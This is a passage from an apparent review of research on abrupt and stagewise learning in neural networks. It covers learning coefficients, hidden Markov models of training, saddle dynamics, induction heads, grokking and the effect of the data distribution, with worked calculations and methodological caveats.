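In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions produce its training examples, so the original theory does not apply directly. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replaced the loss with *regret*, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the model's average reward. They proved a version of the free-energy formula for reinforcement learning under certain conditions. The main condition holds, for example, when the environment has no chance events and the network can represent a perfect strategy.

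They tested the idea on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 cells. In some episodes the cheese was always in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. In a typical run the mouse went through three phases:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese on the way if it could.
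3. It went directly to the cheese.

Regret stayed nearly level within each phase and fell quickly between phases, while the coefficient rose. Across 25 seeds, the mean coefficient was 28.4 (standard deviation 5.7) in the first phase, 126.2 (47.0) in the second and 328.7 (85.2) in the third. This agrees with the prediction that learning moves from simple strategies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

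The evidence is cleaner than in the language model in one respect, because Elliott and colleagues identified the phases from the mouse's behaviour rather than from the coefficient. They defined each phase as a type of strategy and assigned a checkpoint to a phase if the mouse's strategy was close enough to that type. However, they chose the settings for the 25 runs to maximise the proportion with two transitions, so the runs show how the coefficient behaves when the stages occur, but not how often the stages occur.

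Other settings produced different sequences of phases. Elliott and colleagues tried twelve combinations of cheese placement and discount factor, the number that sets how much a delayed reward counts, with 14 or 15 seeds each. When delay reduced the reward only slightly and the cheese was more often away from the corner, the mouse went straight from the first phase to the third. Even in this tiny environment, the second phase depended on the task's incentives, and not every run had to pass through it.

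### Hidden Markov models of the weights

A *hidden Markov model* describes a series of measurements as the output of a system that moves between a few unobserved states. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state, and each state has its own typical measurements. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted such models to neural network training in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. For each checkpoint, they computed 14 statistics of the network, including the average size of its weights, their variance and how strongly each layer can stretch its input. They standardised these statistics and fitted one hidden Markov model to many runs of the same task with different seeds. A transition is a checkpoint at which the fitted model assigns the network to a new state.

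The researcher has to decide how many states the model may have. More states always allow a closer fit, so Hu and colleagues chose the number with the lowest *Bayesian information criterion*:

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L̂)

Here k is the number of adjustable values in the hidden Markov model, n is the number of observations and L̂ is the probability the model gives the data. With 14 statistics, each state needs 14 averages and 105 variances and covariances. Going from five states to six adds about 130 adjustable values, including the new transition probabilities. With 1,000 observations, the sixth state would have to raise the log-probability of the data by about 450 to justify including it.

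Hu and colleagues settled on between three and six states for the tasks in their main comparison:

| Task | Hidden Markov model with 14 statistics | Hidden Markov model with weight size only | Clustering without time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (addition that wraps around at 113) | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Modular addition with more stable training | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Sparse parities (a puzzle about three relevant bits out of 40) | 6 | 13 | 16 |
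| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 with less stable training | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The researchers used the criterion to choose every number in the table, yet the number of states for ordinary CIFAR-100 training could be 5, 10 or 16. The clustering method tended to use as many groups as the researchers allowed. They preferred fewer states because these are easier to interpret, which is sensible but is not evidence that training has that many stages.

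CIFAR-100 also shows the method's main weakness. Hu and colleagues describe learning on this task as smooth, and the size of the weights grew steadily, but the model still divided the run into five states. It can represent a steady drift only by cutting it into states. The criterion compares models with different numbers of states, but never compares them with a model that has no states. To argue for real stages, a researcher would have to show that the states fit better than a smooth curve.

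The paths that runs take between states are more informative than the number of states. All 40 ordinary CIFAR-100 runs passed through the same states in the same order. On modular addition, some runs went directly from the starting state to the state in which they solved unseen problems, while others passed through one or two extra states and took longer. Hu and colleagues call an extra state a *detour* if some runs succeed without visiting it and time spent there correlates with slower learning.

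The share of checkpoints that a run spent in each state accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in learning time on modular addition. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a slow run necessarily spends more of its checkpoints in the states before success. The figure also describes complete runs and is not a forecast. An intervention was more useful. Adding layer normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network at a steady scale, and using smaller batches made the network learn modular addition about 30 times faster and removed the detours. The detours were therefore a feature of the original training recipe and not a requirement of the task.

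Van der Wal and colleagues also built training maps from the weight statistics of all fifty *PolyPythias* runs to characterise stable training and look for early signs of trouble. Two runs stood out, both of models with 410 million weights, and they were the only two whose loss suddenly spiked.

Van der Wal and colleagues also used test scores and the models' internal representations to identify the broad phases they report. The test scores cannot precisely locate the boundary near step 10,000 because, to save computing time, the researchers evaluated the models only at steps 1,000 and 3,000 and then every 10,000 steps. A change in accuracy that seems to occur near step 10,000 could therefore have occurred anywhere between steps 3,000 and 13,000.

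### Splitting the loss by example and direction

A smooth loss curve may be the sum of many sudden improvements. If a model learned 1,000 equally important skills one after another, each within 100 steps, its average loss would fall in a straight line for 100,000 steps. The line would be the same if the model learned all the skills slowly and at the same time, so the total loss is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

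*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) tracks the loss on each example instead of averaging over all examples. But one example may require several skills. An addition problem can involve both reading the right digit and carrying a one, and its loss may fall when the model gets better at either. The paper therefore also splits each change in loss by the direction in which the weights moved.

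Their method is called POLCA, for projection-oriented loss change allocation. At each checkpoint they find the directions in which the loss surface curves most strongly, and add them to a growing list of directions at right angles to one another. They discard any direction along which movement raised the average loss over the whole run. For example x and direction b, the change in loss between checkpoints t and t+1 is approximately

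ΔL_b(x) ≈ ⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩ + a correction for curvature

The first bracket is the slope of the example's loss along b, and the second is the distance the weights moved along b. If the slope is −0.5 nats per unit and the weights move 0.2 units, the contribution is a fall of 0.1 nats. Adding up these contributions gives each example a separate learning curve for every direction. A clustering program then groups examples whose curves change together.

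Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the method on a model that adds two three-digit numbers. Ordinary loss curves for individual examples fell into groups by digit position. Splitting the curves by direction also revealed a group of examples that involve carrying. Because the skills needed for addition are known, the researchers could check that this group corresponds to a real skill. They also report interpretable groups in an English language model, where no complete list of skills exists to check against.

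One method dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve's slope changes most between one interval and the next. The breakthrough counts as *hidden* if the average date for a group falls after the total loss has flattened. This rule gives a date to any curve, even a straight line with a little noise, so a date alone is not evidence of a sharp transition. Such evidence would require measuring how much of the curve's fall happens around that date, for example with the 10-to-90 per cent measure of sharpness.

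POLCA's results also depend on the choice of directions. The method assumes that a skill develops along a fixed straight line through weight space, but a network might build the skill along a curved path. Its formula is an approximation that becomes less reliable if the weights move far between checkpoints. Because the method searches many directions and groups, some groups may also look meaningful by chance. Finding the same groups with new seeds and new examples would be a good check.

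### What many seeds reveal

The fourth approach is to examine the whole distribution of scores across runs at the same checkpoint. When that distribution has two peaks, a transition consists of runs moving from the low peak to the high one. Psychologists treat two peaks as one of the "catastrophe flags", which are signs of a true discontinuity.

Suppose a skill either works or fails completely, and three in ten training runs acquire it in a small model and seven in ten in a larger one. The average score rises from 0.3 to 0.7, though each run scores either 0 or 1. A developer who trains only one model of each size has a 49 per cent chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed. The skill would then seem to appear suddenly with size, even though the larger size had only made it more likely.

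The CIFAR-100 runs with less stable training come close to this pattern. Hu and colleagues removed two features that keep image networks steady during training, then trained with 40 different seeds. Runs that took one path out of the starting state reached the chosen accuracy after about 3,500 steps on average, and runs that took the other needed about 7,300. The overall average of roughly 4,600 steps is not typical of either path. The slow runs varied widely, however, so the distribution looks more like a compact group with a long tail than two clean peaks.

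A common way to screen for unusual runs can miss cases where the scores form two separate groups. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged a run if its final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average of the ten seeds. This works well for one bad run. But if three of the ten runs fail equally and the other seven succeed equally, the failures widen the spread so much that they lie only about 1.5 standard deviations from the average, and the rule would flag none of them. Plotting all ten scores would show the split.

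Runs with similar scores may have learned different things. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models that differed only in their seed, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On two science tests, agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, so the models often got different questions right.

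Training with ten seeds costs ten times as much as a single run and still gives only a rough picture of the distribution of outcomes. If one run in ten behaves differently, there is about a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten will show it.

### The methods compared

| Method | What researchers compute | What counts as a transition | What they found | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient | How quickly loss rises around a checkpoint | A period of change between two flat points in the coefficient's curve | Five stages in a small language model; rising complexity across three phases of a grid task | Boundaries depend on smoothing and time axis; checkpoints are rarely at a minimum |
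| Hidden Markov model | A few states that summarise weight statistics | A move to another state | Single paths in stable training, forks and detours in unstable training | The model cuts smooth change into states |
| POLCA | Each example's loss along separate directions of weight movement | The sharpest bend in the curves of a group of examples | Learning to carry in addition, which ordinary loss curves did not isolate | The rule finds a bend in every curve |
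| Distribution over seeds | Scores of many runs at the same checkpoint | Runs moving from a low group of scores to a high one | Fast and slow groups in unstable image training | Few seeds give a poor picture of the distribution |

The methods fail in different ways, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than any one result. A researcher could use POLCA to find a group of examples that improve together, check whether the local learning coefficient changes at the same time, and repeat the run with many seeds. The hidden Markov model is most useful for comparing the training trajectories of those runs.

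### Do internal and behavioural transitions coincide?

In the small language model, the stages matched changes in behaviour only roughly. The five stages cover the entire run, so any new behaviour must fall inside one of them, and a match is persuasive only if the behaviour starts or ends near a boundary. The model's first use of position met this condition. The induction circuit fit less neatly. The heads that would form it began to read from one another's output during LM2, before Hoogland and colleagues could measure any related change in attention or in the model's predictions. The attention patterns then developed through LM3 and LM4, and predictions late in texts improved in LM4. A researcher who watched only test scores would have dated the change thousands of steps after it began.

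The timing of changes in the Pythia models is also consistent with a link between structure and behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy began to improve around step 1,000, or about two billion tokens. They note that Olsson and colleagues had found that induction heads form at about 2.5 billion tokens, and that Tigges and colleagues saw several kinds of circuit form in Pythia between two and ten billion. The overlap is encouraging but loose, because the upper end of that range is five times the lower. Baherwani and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the structure, by swapping attention patterns, and measured the effect on behaviour.

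Internal changes can also happen with little or no visible effect. In the grid task, the coefficient fell gradually late in the third phase while the mouse's strategy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was simplifying how the model represented the same strategy. Hu and colleagues saw something similar in five training runs of BERT, an older language model. The average weight rose at first in some runs and fell in others, but all five ended at about the same value, and their losses fell at roughly the same rate.

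Whether an internal change shows up in a model's behaviour depends on which inputs researchers test. During two later stages of the linear-rule experiment, the model kept improving on ordinary inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. Someone who tested only ordinary inputs would have seen steady progress and concluded that the internal change had no effect on behaviour.

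## How learning can jump when the data do not change

A network can make almost no visible progress for a long time and then improve quickly, even if its data distribution and learning rate stay the same. The simplest example is a network whose whole learning curve follows from one equation.

### A network with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer. Each unit only adds up its weighted inputs, so the network is *linear*. If the hidden layer is large enough, the network can represent the same relationships between inputs and outputs as a single layer of weights, but the second layer changes how the network learns them.

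Each pattern in the data links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. If the inputs are names of living things and the outputs are their properties, one pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, extracts these patterns from the correlations between inputs and outputs and gives each one a strength, s.

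For a single pattern, let a be the strength of the connection from the input to the hidden layer, and b the strength of the connection from the hidden layer to the output. The network reproduces the pattern with strength u = ab, and its error on that pattern is ½(s − ab)². With small steps, gradient descent follows

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t is training time and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. a grows at a rate proportional to b, and b grows at a rate proportional to a. When both are close to zero, they grow slowly, even though the error is still large.

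If a and b start out equal, they stay equal. Then u = a², so du/dt = 2a · da/dt, and the two equations become one:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s/τ. For a pattern of strength 3, u takes about as long to double from 0.001 to 0.002 as from 0.1 to 0.2, but only the second doubling makes a noticeable difference to the error. Growth slows again as u approaches s. Integrating the equation from a starting value u₀ gives the time needed to reach any value of u:

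t = (τ/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

The network is halfway to learning the pattern when u = s/2, which happens at

t½ = (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1)

If two patterns have strengths 3 and 1, with u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, the stronger pattern reaches its halfway point at ln(2,999)/6, or about 1.33, and the weaker one at ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. With a learning rate of 0.001, τ is 1,000 and the two times are about 1,330 and 3,450 passes through the data. The total error starts at about 5, falls to about 0.5 as the network learns the stronger pattern, then levels off before the network learns the weaker one.

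A network with only one layer of weights would follow τ dw/dt = s − w instead. Starting from zero, it improves fastest at the beginning, and every pattern reaches its halfway point at 0.69τ, whatever its strength. The larger network has a plateau and an order of learning because it multiplies one layer's weights by the other's.

### Why smaller starting weights sharpen the jump

u takes about 2.2τ/s to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of s, almost regardless of its starting value u₀. A smaller u₀ lengthens the wait before the rise, so the rise is shorter relative to the training before it. The table shows this for the same two patterns, with τ = 1. As before, a lower sharpness value means a more sudden change.

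| Starting value u₀ | Halfway time, s = 3 | Halfway time, s = 1 | Time between 90% of the first pattern and 10% of the second | Sharpness, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.49 | 6.91 | 2.96 | 0.32 |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.79 | 13.82 | 7.56 | 0.16 |

The effect is logarithmic, so squaring a small u₀ roughly doubles the wait and halves the sharpness value. A sharpness of 0.1 would require a u₀ of about 10⁻¹⁹. The equation therefore explains plateaus and stages well, but it would produce a very abrupt jump late in training only if the starting weights were extremely small.

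The exact solution also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights line up with the patterns so that the patterns do not interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks with small random starting weights to test whether the result held without that alignment. On a task with 32 items, each with 1,000 features, the learning curves stayed close to the exact solution. A network with a nonlinear activation function, tanh, behaved similarly on this task, but they warn that the match probably depends on the problem.

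### Intrinsic does not mean independent of the data

In this network, each pattern's strength s is a property of the data, so shuffling the examples doesn't change it. If the steps are small enough for the equation to hold, changing the learning-rate curve only changes how quickly the network learns, so it still learns the stronger pattern first. The sequence is therefore an intrinsic progression.

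Changing the data can reverse the order in which the network learns the patterns. Raising the weaker pattern's strength from 1 to 4 cuts its halfway time from 3.45 to 1.04, so the network learns it before the pattern of strength 3. The update rule makes the network learn stronger patterns sooner, but the data determine which pattern is stronger.

The seed matters less here, because the pattern of strength 1 would need a u₀ about 65 times as large to be learned before the pattern of strength 3. Small random differences in the starting weights would change when each pattern is learned, but would rarely change the order when the strengths are this far apart. They could easily change the order if the strengths were nearly equal.

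### From saddle to saddle

At a = b = 0, the gradient in the two-layer network is zero, but the loss falls if both weights grow together. Such a point is called a *saddle*. Like the top of a mountain pass, it is level but slopes down in some directions. If a network starts near a saddle, its weights change slowly until they reach a steeper slope. The example with two patterns has a second saddle, where the network has learned the first pattern but none of the second.

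Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended this picture to other kinds of network. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its lowest possible loss, and a second unit is added with all its weights at zero. In many architectures, the output does not change and the gradient remains zero, so gradient descent would stop there in the wider network too. But the wider network can usually reach a lower loss, so this point is generally a saddle rather than a minimum. Networks with many units have a series of these points, for solutions that need one unit, two units and so on.

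Paths also connect these points. If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. A network near such a path moves from one saddle towards the next, adding one or a few effective units each time. In attention the units are heads, and in image networks they are the small filters that scan a picture. In this theory, a "simple" solution is one that needs few units, which may not be what a person would find simple.

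Zhang and colleagues found two mechanisms that make a network recruit units one at a time instead of all together. In linear networks, the delays come from the data, since stronger patterns grow faster across all the units. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, the delays come from the random starting weights. Several weights multiply one another, so a unit that starts slightly ahead increases its lead over the rest.

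The equation dv/dt = v² shows how large this advantage can become. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second has reached only 0.038. With exponential growth at equal rates, the second would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the two mechanisms respond differently to the same changes. Adding units had little effect on the linear network but shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, because the largest of many random starting values lie closer together than the largest of a few. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau except the first from the linear network but only shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention. An experimenter can test whether a delay comes from the data by making the patterns equally strong, and can test the role of the starting weights by adding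 heads.

Learning can happen in stages even without small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large weights that made it act like a narrower one. The loss fell immediately, then went through plateaus and drops. But large, fully random starting weights generally do not produce these stages, because they put the network too far from the paths between saddles.

The theory covers networks simpler than modern language models. Zhang and colleagues analysed the timing only for two-layer networks, although they saw similar stages in simulations of deeper ones. They also found that tanh networks are an exception, because they learn a simple solution early but do not necessarily pass from saddle to saddle afterwards. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved results about how deep networks with a common activation function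 leave the first saddle, and suggested that they then visit others. These results make saddles a plausible cause of plateaus in large models, but other causes remain possible.

### Induction heads

The best-known jump in transformers is the formation of the induction circuit. One of its attention heads passes each token's identity to the next position. A later one, the *induction head*, uses this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as a sharp improvement in *in-context learning*, the use of earlier text to predict later text. The change also appeared as a bump in the training loss.

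They measured in-context learning as the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. The more a model benefits from the extra 450 tokens, the more negative this number becomes. The measure covers every way earlier text can help, not just copying, so it did not have to match the formation of induction heads.

To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to alter whether and when induction heads could form, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted correspondingly. Disabling the heads in small trained models also greatly reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, but mainly correlational for large ones. Barez and colleagues likewise cite causal evidence from an attention-only model.

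A common explanation for the suddenness is that neither head reduces the loss without the other. The head that finds an earlier match uses information from the previous-token head, but training does little to strengthen the previous-token head until another head can use its output. This resembles the linear network, where a and b each grow slowly while the other is small.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues examined this explanation in a two-layer transformer. Each training example showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image of one of those characters. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed randomly from example to example, so the model could not memorise each character's label.

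At first the model learned that the answer must be one of the two labels it had just seen. This raised its accuracy from 20 per cent, the chance level for five labels, to 50 per cent, where it stayed for some time. Induction heads then formed and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent. The model also matched characters that had not appeared in training, which shows that it had learned a general procedure.

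Singh and colleagues held selected internal signals at chosen values throughout training, a method they call *clamping*. Clamping can show what a network needs to learn, whereas disabling a head after training shows only what the finished network uses. They identified three parts of the circuit that developed smoothly, and argue that interaction among these parts may produce the jump. One copies the chosen label to the output, a step that earlier work had often treated as easy.

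Parts that improve smoothly can combine to make performance rise faster. If three parts improve at a constant rate from 0 to 1 and performance depends on their product, performance is 0.13 when each part is at 0.5 and 0.73 when each is at 0.9. Its sharpness is 0.63, compared with 1.6 for each part alone (lower values mean a sharper rise). The formula is the same as for exact-match scoring of a three-token answer, but here the multiplication happens inside the network and can affect the loss. Multiplication alone would not make the change very sharp, so the parts probably also speed up one another's learning.

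Singh and colleagues also trained the model with only one second-layer head active at a time. Each head could learn the task alone, but they learned it at different times, and all were slower than the full model. When all the heads were active, the one that had learned fastest alone emerged first and became the strongest. Extra heads therefore sped up learning even though the finished model did not need them. This fits the finding that more heads shorten the plateaus in linear self-attention.

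### Waiting for the right attention pattern

In these experiments, attention seems slow to develop. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, by Gopalani and Hu, tests this more directly. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head on sequences of 16 numbers. The model had to copy the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, with sums wrapping around at 17. Each step used 256 new examples from the same distribution, and the learning rate never changed, so neither a new kind of data nor a planned change in training could have caused a jump.

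The loss nevertheless stayed on a plateau and then dropped. During the plateau, the model copied the first number correctly but answered the sums poorly. It also tended to repeat itself. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 per cent of its outputs were the same as the next output, and its internal representations of different positions had become nearly parallel.

Each sum in the task depends on exactly two inputs, so the best attention pattern is known. Gopalani and Hu could measure progress by the share of attention on the right positions. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150 it increased noticeably while the loss hardly changed, so the model was making progress that was not visible in the loss.

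They then multiplied the attention at the correct positions by 10 during training, and the model learned sooner. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, learning took much longer. In another experiment, they gave the model its final attention weights and embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, and retrained the remaining layers from random weights. The plateau nearly disappeared. Giving the model the final weights of its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, did not have this effect.

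These interventions are strong evidence that attention causes the plateau in this model, but weaker evidence about why the loss then falls so fast. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, had raised the same objection to an earlier explanation based on softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into weights. They argued that shortening a plateau does not explain why the drop at its end is sudden. Gopalani and Hu's main model had a plateau without softmax, so softmax cannot be necessary for one.

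The retraining experiment suggests a possible reason for the sudden drop. The later layers learn quickly if the right information already reaches them, so they may be unable to do much until attention is good enough, and then reduce the loss rapidly. Gopalani and Hu do not explain why attention learns so slowly.

Part of their account also holds for language models. In four Pythia models, internal representations became nearly parallel within a few steps of training. In OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, the average similarity between representations was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600, where 1 means parallel. The check covered only this collapse of representations and, for Pythia, the repeated outputs, so it did not test whether slow attention learning delays particular skills in those models.

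### Sparse patterns and random dates

Baherwani and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence from language models. They transplanted attention patterns from just after a jump in Pythia to just before it, using up to 16 heads per skill. The probability of the correct token rose more as they included more heads. The repetition task, for example, needed both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that copies. The method also worked on other skills, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

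Their main results use one prompt per skill. Different prompts for the same skill crossed the threshold at different steps, even though they relied on many of the same heads. A score averaged over many prompts will therefore rise more gradually than the probability on one prompt. They found abrupt improvement on particular prompts, which does not imply that a whole skill arrives at once.

Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on invented tasks so that they could control how hard an attention pattern is to find. In one task, the model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on three of the input bits. It was 1 if an odd number of those three were 1, and 0 otherwise. The total loss alternated between long plateaus and sudden drops, and each drop came from the model learning one output bit. In the example they examined, two attention heads spread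 their attention almost evenly at step 2,500 but focused on the right inputs by step 3,000.

The transformer learned the output bits in a different order with different seeds. Every output bit follows the same kind of rule, so little in the data favors learning one before another. This task shows that learning can regularly happen in jumps without passing through a fixed sequence of stages.

The difficulty depended on *sparsity*, the share of the input that matters for each output. Patterns that used about half the bits were the hardest. This fits the number of possible patterns, since there are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and only one way to choose all 16. With 8 relevant bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits.

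In the second task, longer inputs also changed the loss curve from smooth to abrupt. The model saw successive rows of coloured cells and had to predict the next row. Each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the row above, and this rule kept the same form at every row length. With 512 cells per row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length they compared.

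More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head is a separate chance to find a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one early. This could explain why larger Pythia models acquire skills sooner on average and why the timing varies between seeds. The evidence is limited to models with fewer than a billion weights and to fairly elementary skills. The invented tasks also use patterns tied to fixed positions, while the position an induction head must attend to depends on the text.

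### Suppressing a grammatical structure during training

Transplanting attention between checkpoints shows what a model needs at one moment, but not what happens if the structure never forms. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by interfering with the training of BERT, a model that learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides.

Some attention heads in BERT specialise in grammatical relationships. In "the dog chased a red ball", a head may connect "ball" with "red". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and measured it by how accurately they could recover a sentence's grammatical links from the attention weights. They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a test of whether the model assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in each pair, where guessing would score 0.5.

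In all three seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure formed abruptly at the start of this drop, and the BLiMP score began to climb shortly afterwards. The change did not coincide with the end of the learning-rate warm-up, which was at step 10,000. The researchers still found the jumps when they used continuous measures.

To change the structure, they added a term to the loss:

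L = L(prediction) + λ · Σ γ

Here γ is the attention between two grammatically linked words, and the sum runs over all such links in the text. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Training | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Average on other language tasks, after further training on each | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
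| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure removed the jump in grammatical ability and lowered the final BLiMP score to 0.67. This is better evidence than a correlation, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation across seeds between the strength of the structure and the model's abilities. They conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. But 0.67 is still well above chance, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost. The structure seems necessary for the jump but for only part of the ability.

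The penalty may also do more than remove one structure. It discourages attention to words that often help with prediction, whether or not the model uses them for grammar, and losing that information could cause some of the damage.

Promoting the structure did not raise the final BLiMP score, and it made the other two results much worse. Suppressing it throughout training made a different improvement happen earlier, at about step 6,000. Chen and colleagues interpret this improvement as a sign of a competing strategy that relies less on grammatical links. Brief suppression may let the model benefit from that strategy before the grammatical structure forms. In these runs, brief suppression made the structure form earlier and slightly lowered the loss, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

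The timing of the change mattered more than these small gains. When suppression lasted too long, the structure's sudden growth did not return after the researchers removed the penalty. Results were worst when they removed it while the alternative strategy was developing. The kind of training text stayed the same throughout, but a planned, temporary change in the objective early in training determined whether the stage could still occur. The stage therefore fails the test for an intrinsic progression, at least under such a strong intervention.

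### Grokking

*Grokking* is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has learned its training examples. Suppose a network trains on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums in addition that wraps around at 113. It may soon memorise the answers to all of these, while its answers to the other sums remain close to guesses. After much more training on the same 30 per cent, its accuracy on the others can rise quickly.

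Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from *abrupt learning*, in which the training loss itself falls suddenly. In grokking, the training loss is already low before performance on new examples starts to improve. Gopalani and Hu add that grokking requires a fixed set of examples. Their own model received new examples at every step and had nothing to memorise, so its training and test losses were practically the same.

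The two kinds of plateau also need different explanations. In the linear network, the error is large during the plateau, but the gradient is small because the weights are near a saddle. In grokking, the gradient is small because the training error has almost disappeared, so something else has to favour a general solution over a memorised one. A common candidate is *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If a general solution can fit the training sums with smaller weights than a memorised one, weight decay gradually favours it. Gopalani and Hu cite several other proposals, including delayed feature learning and properties of softmax attention.

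A large language model trains on much of its pretraining text only once, so grokking has less opportunity to occur than in repeated training on a small dataset, except on text that recurs many times. Researchers can distinguish abrupt learning from grokking by measuring the loss on training examples and on unseen examples at the same checkpoints. In abrupt learning both losses fall together, whereas in grokking the loss on unseen examples falls after the training loss is already low.

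## How the make-up of the data creates or moves a jump

Shuffling spreads each kind of text evenly over a training run, but developers still choose how much of each kind to include. In the linear network, a pattern's strength in the data determined how soon the network learned it. In other networks, the data can also determine whether an ability appears at all and how suddenly.

### Bursts and rare items

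Words in ordinary text are *bursty*, meaning they occur in clusters. A rare surname that appears once on a page will probably appear again soon. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues tested whether this property leads to in-context learning. They trained a transformer on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. Each type of character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights. If the ninth character's type also occurred earlier in the sequence, the model could copy the label from there instead. In bursty sequences, it occurred three times among the first eight characters.

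The researchers tested the two strategies separately. To test copying, they used characters the model had never seen and assigned their labels at random in each sequence. To test memorisation, they used familiar characters that did not occur earlier in the sequence.

As the share of bursty sequences rose, the model became better at copying and worse at memorising. Raising the number of character types from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Even when the model saw each type equally often, it memorised 1,600 types much more slowly than 100, so less frequent exposure does not fully explain the effect. Copying emerged only when the data were bursty and contained many rare types.

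When all types were equally common, no model was good at both strategies. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of each type proportional to 1/x^α, where x is its rank from most to least common. With 12,800 types, the ten most common make up 0.08 per cent of all draws if α is 0, 29 per cent if it is 1 and 94 per cent if it is 2. At α = 1, the model memorised the common types and could also copy labels for unfamiliar ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an α of about 1. The best value may differ in other training set-ups.

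The right data were not enough. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never copied better than chance after training on the same data. The transformer's scores measure how well it copied but don't show how suddenly it learned to copy.

### A partial solution before the jump

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a two-layer transformer and examined the jump. The task had 32 labels, of which eight appeared in each sequence. The model first learned to guess one of the eight labels in the sequence, which is enough to raise accuracy from about 3 to 12.5 per cent. Then an induction head formed and accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Singh and colleagues saw a similar partial solution in their model.

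To explain the jump, Reddy reduced the network to three adjustable numbers. One sets how strongly each token attends to the token before it, and another how strongly the final item attends to a match. The third, ξ, measures how well the last part of the network, the classifier, can read the label that attention passes to it. The loss is

ℓ = log[1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′)]

where L is the number of labels in the task and N is the number in each sequence. z is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the sequence, and z′ is its lead over the labels that are absent.

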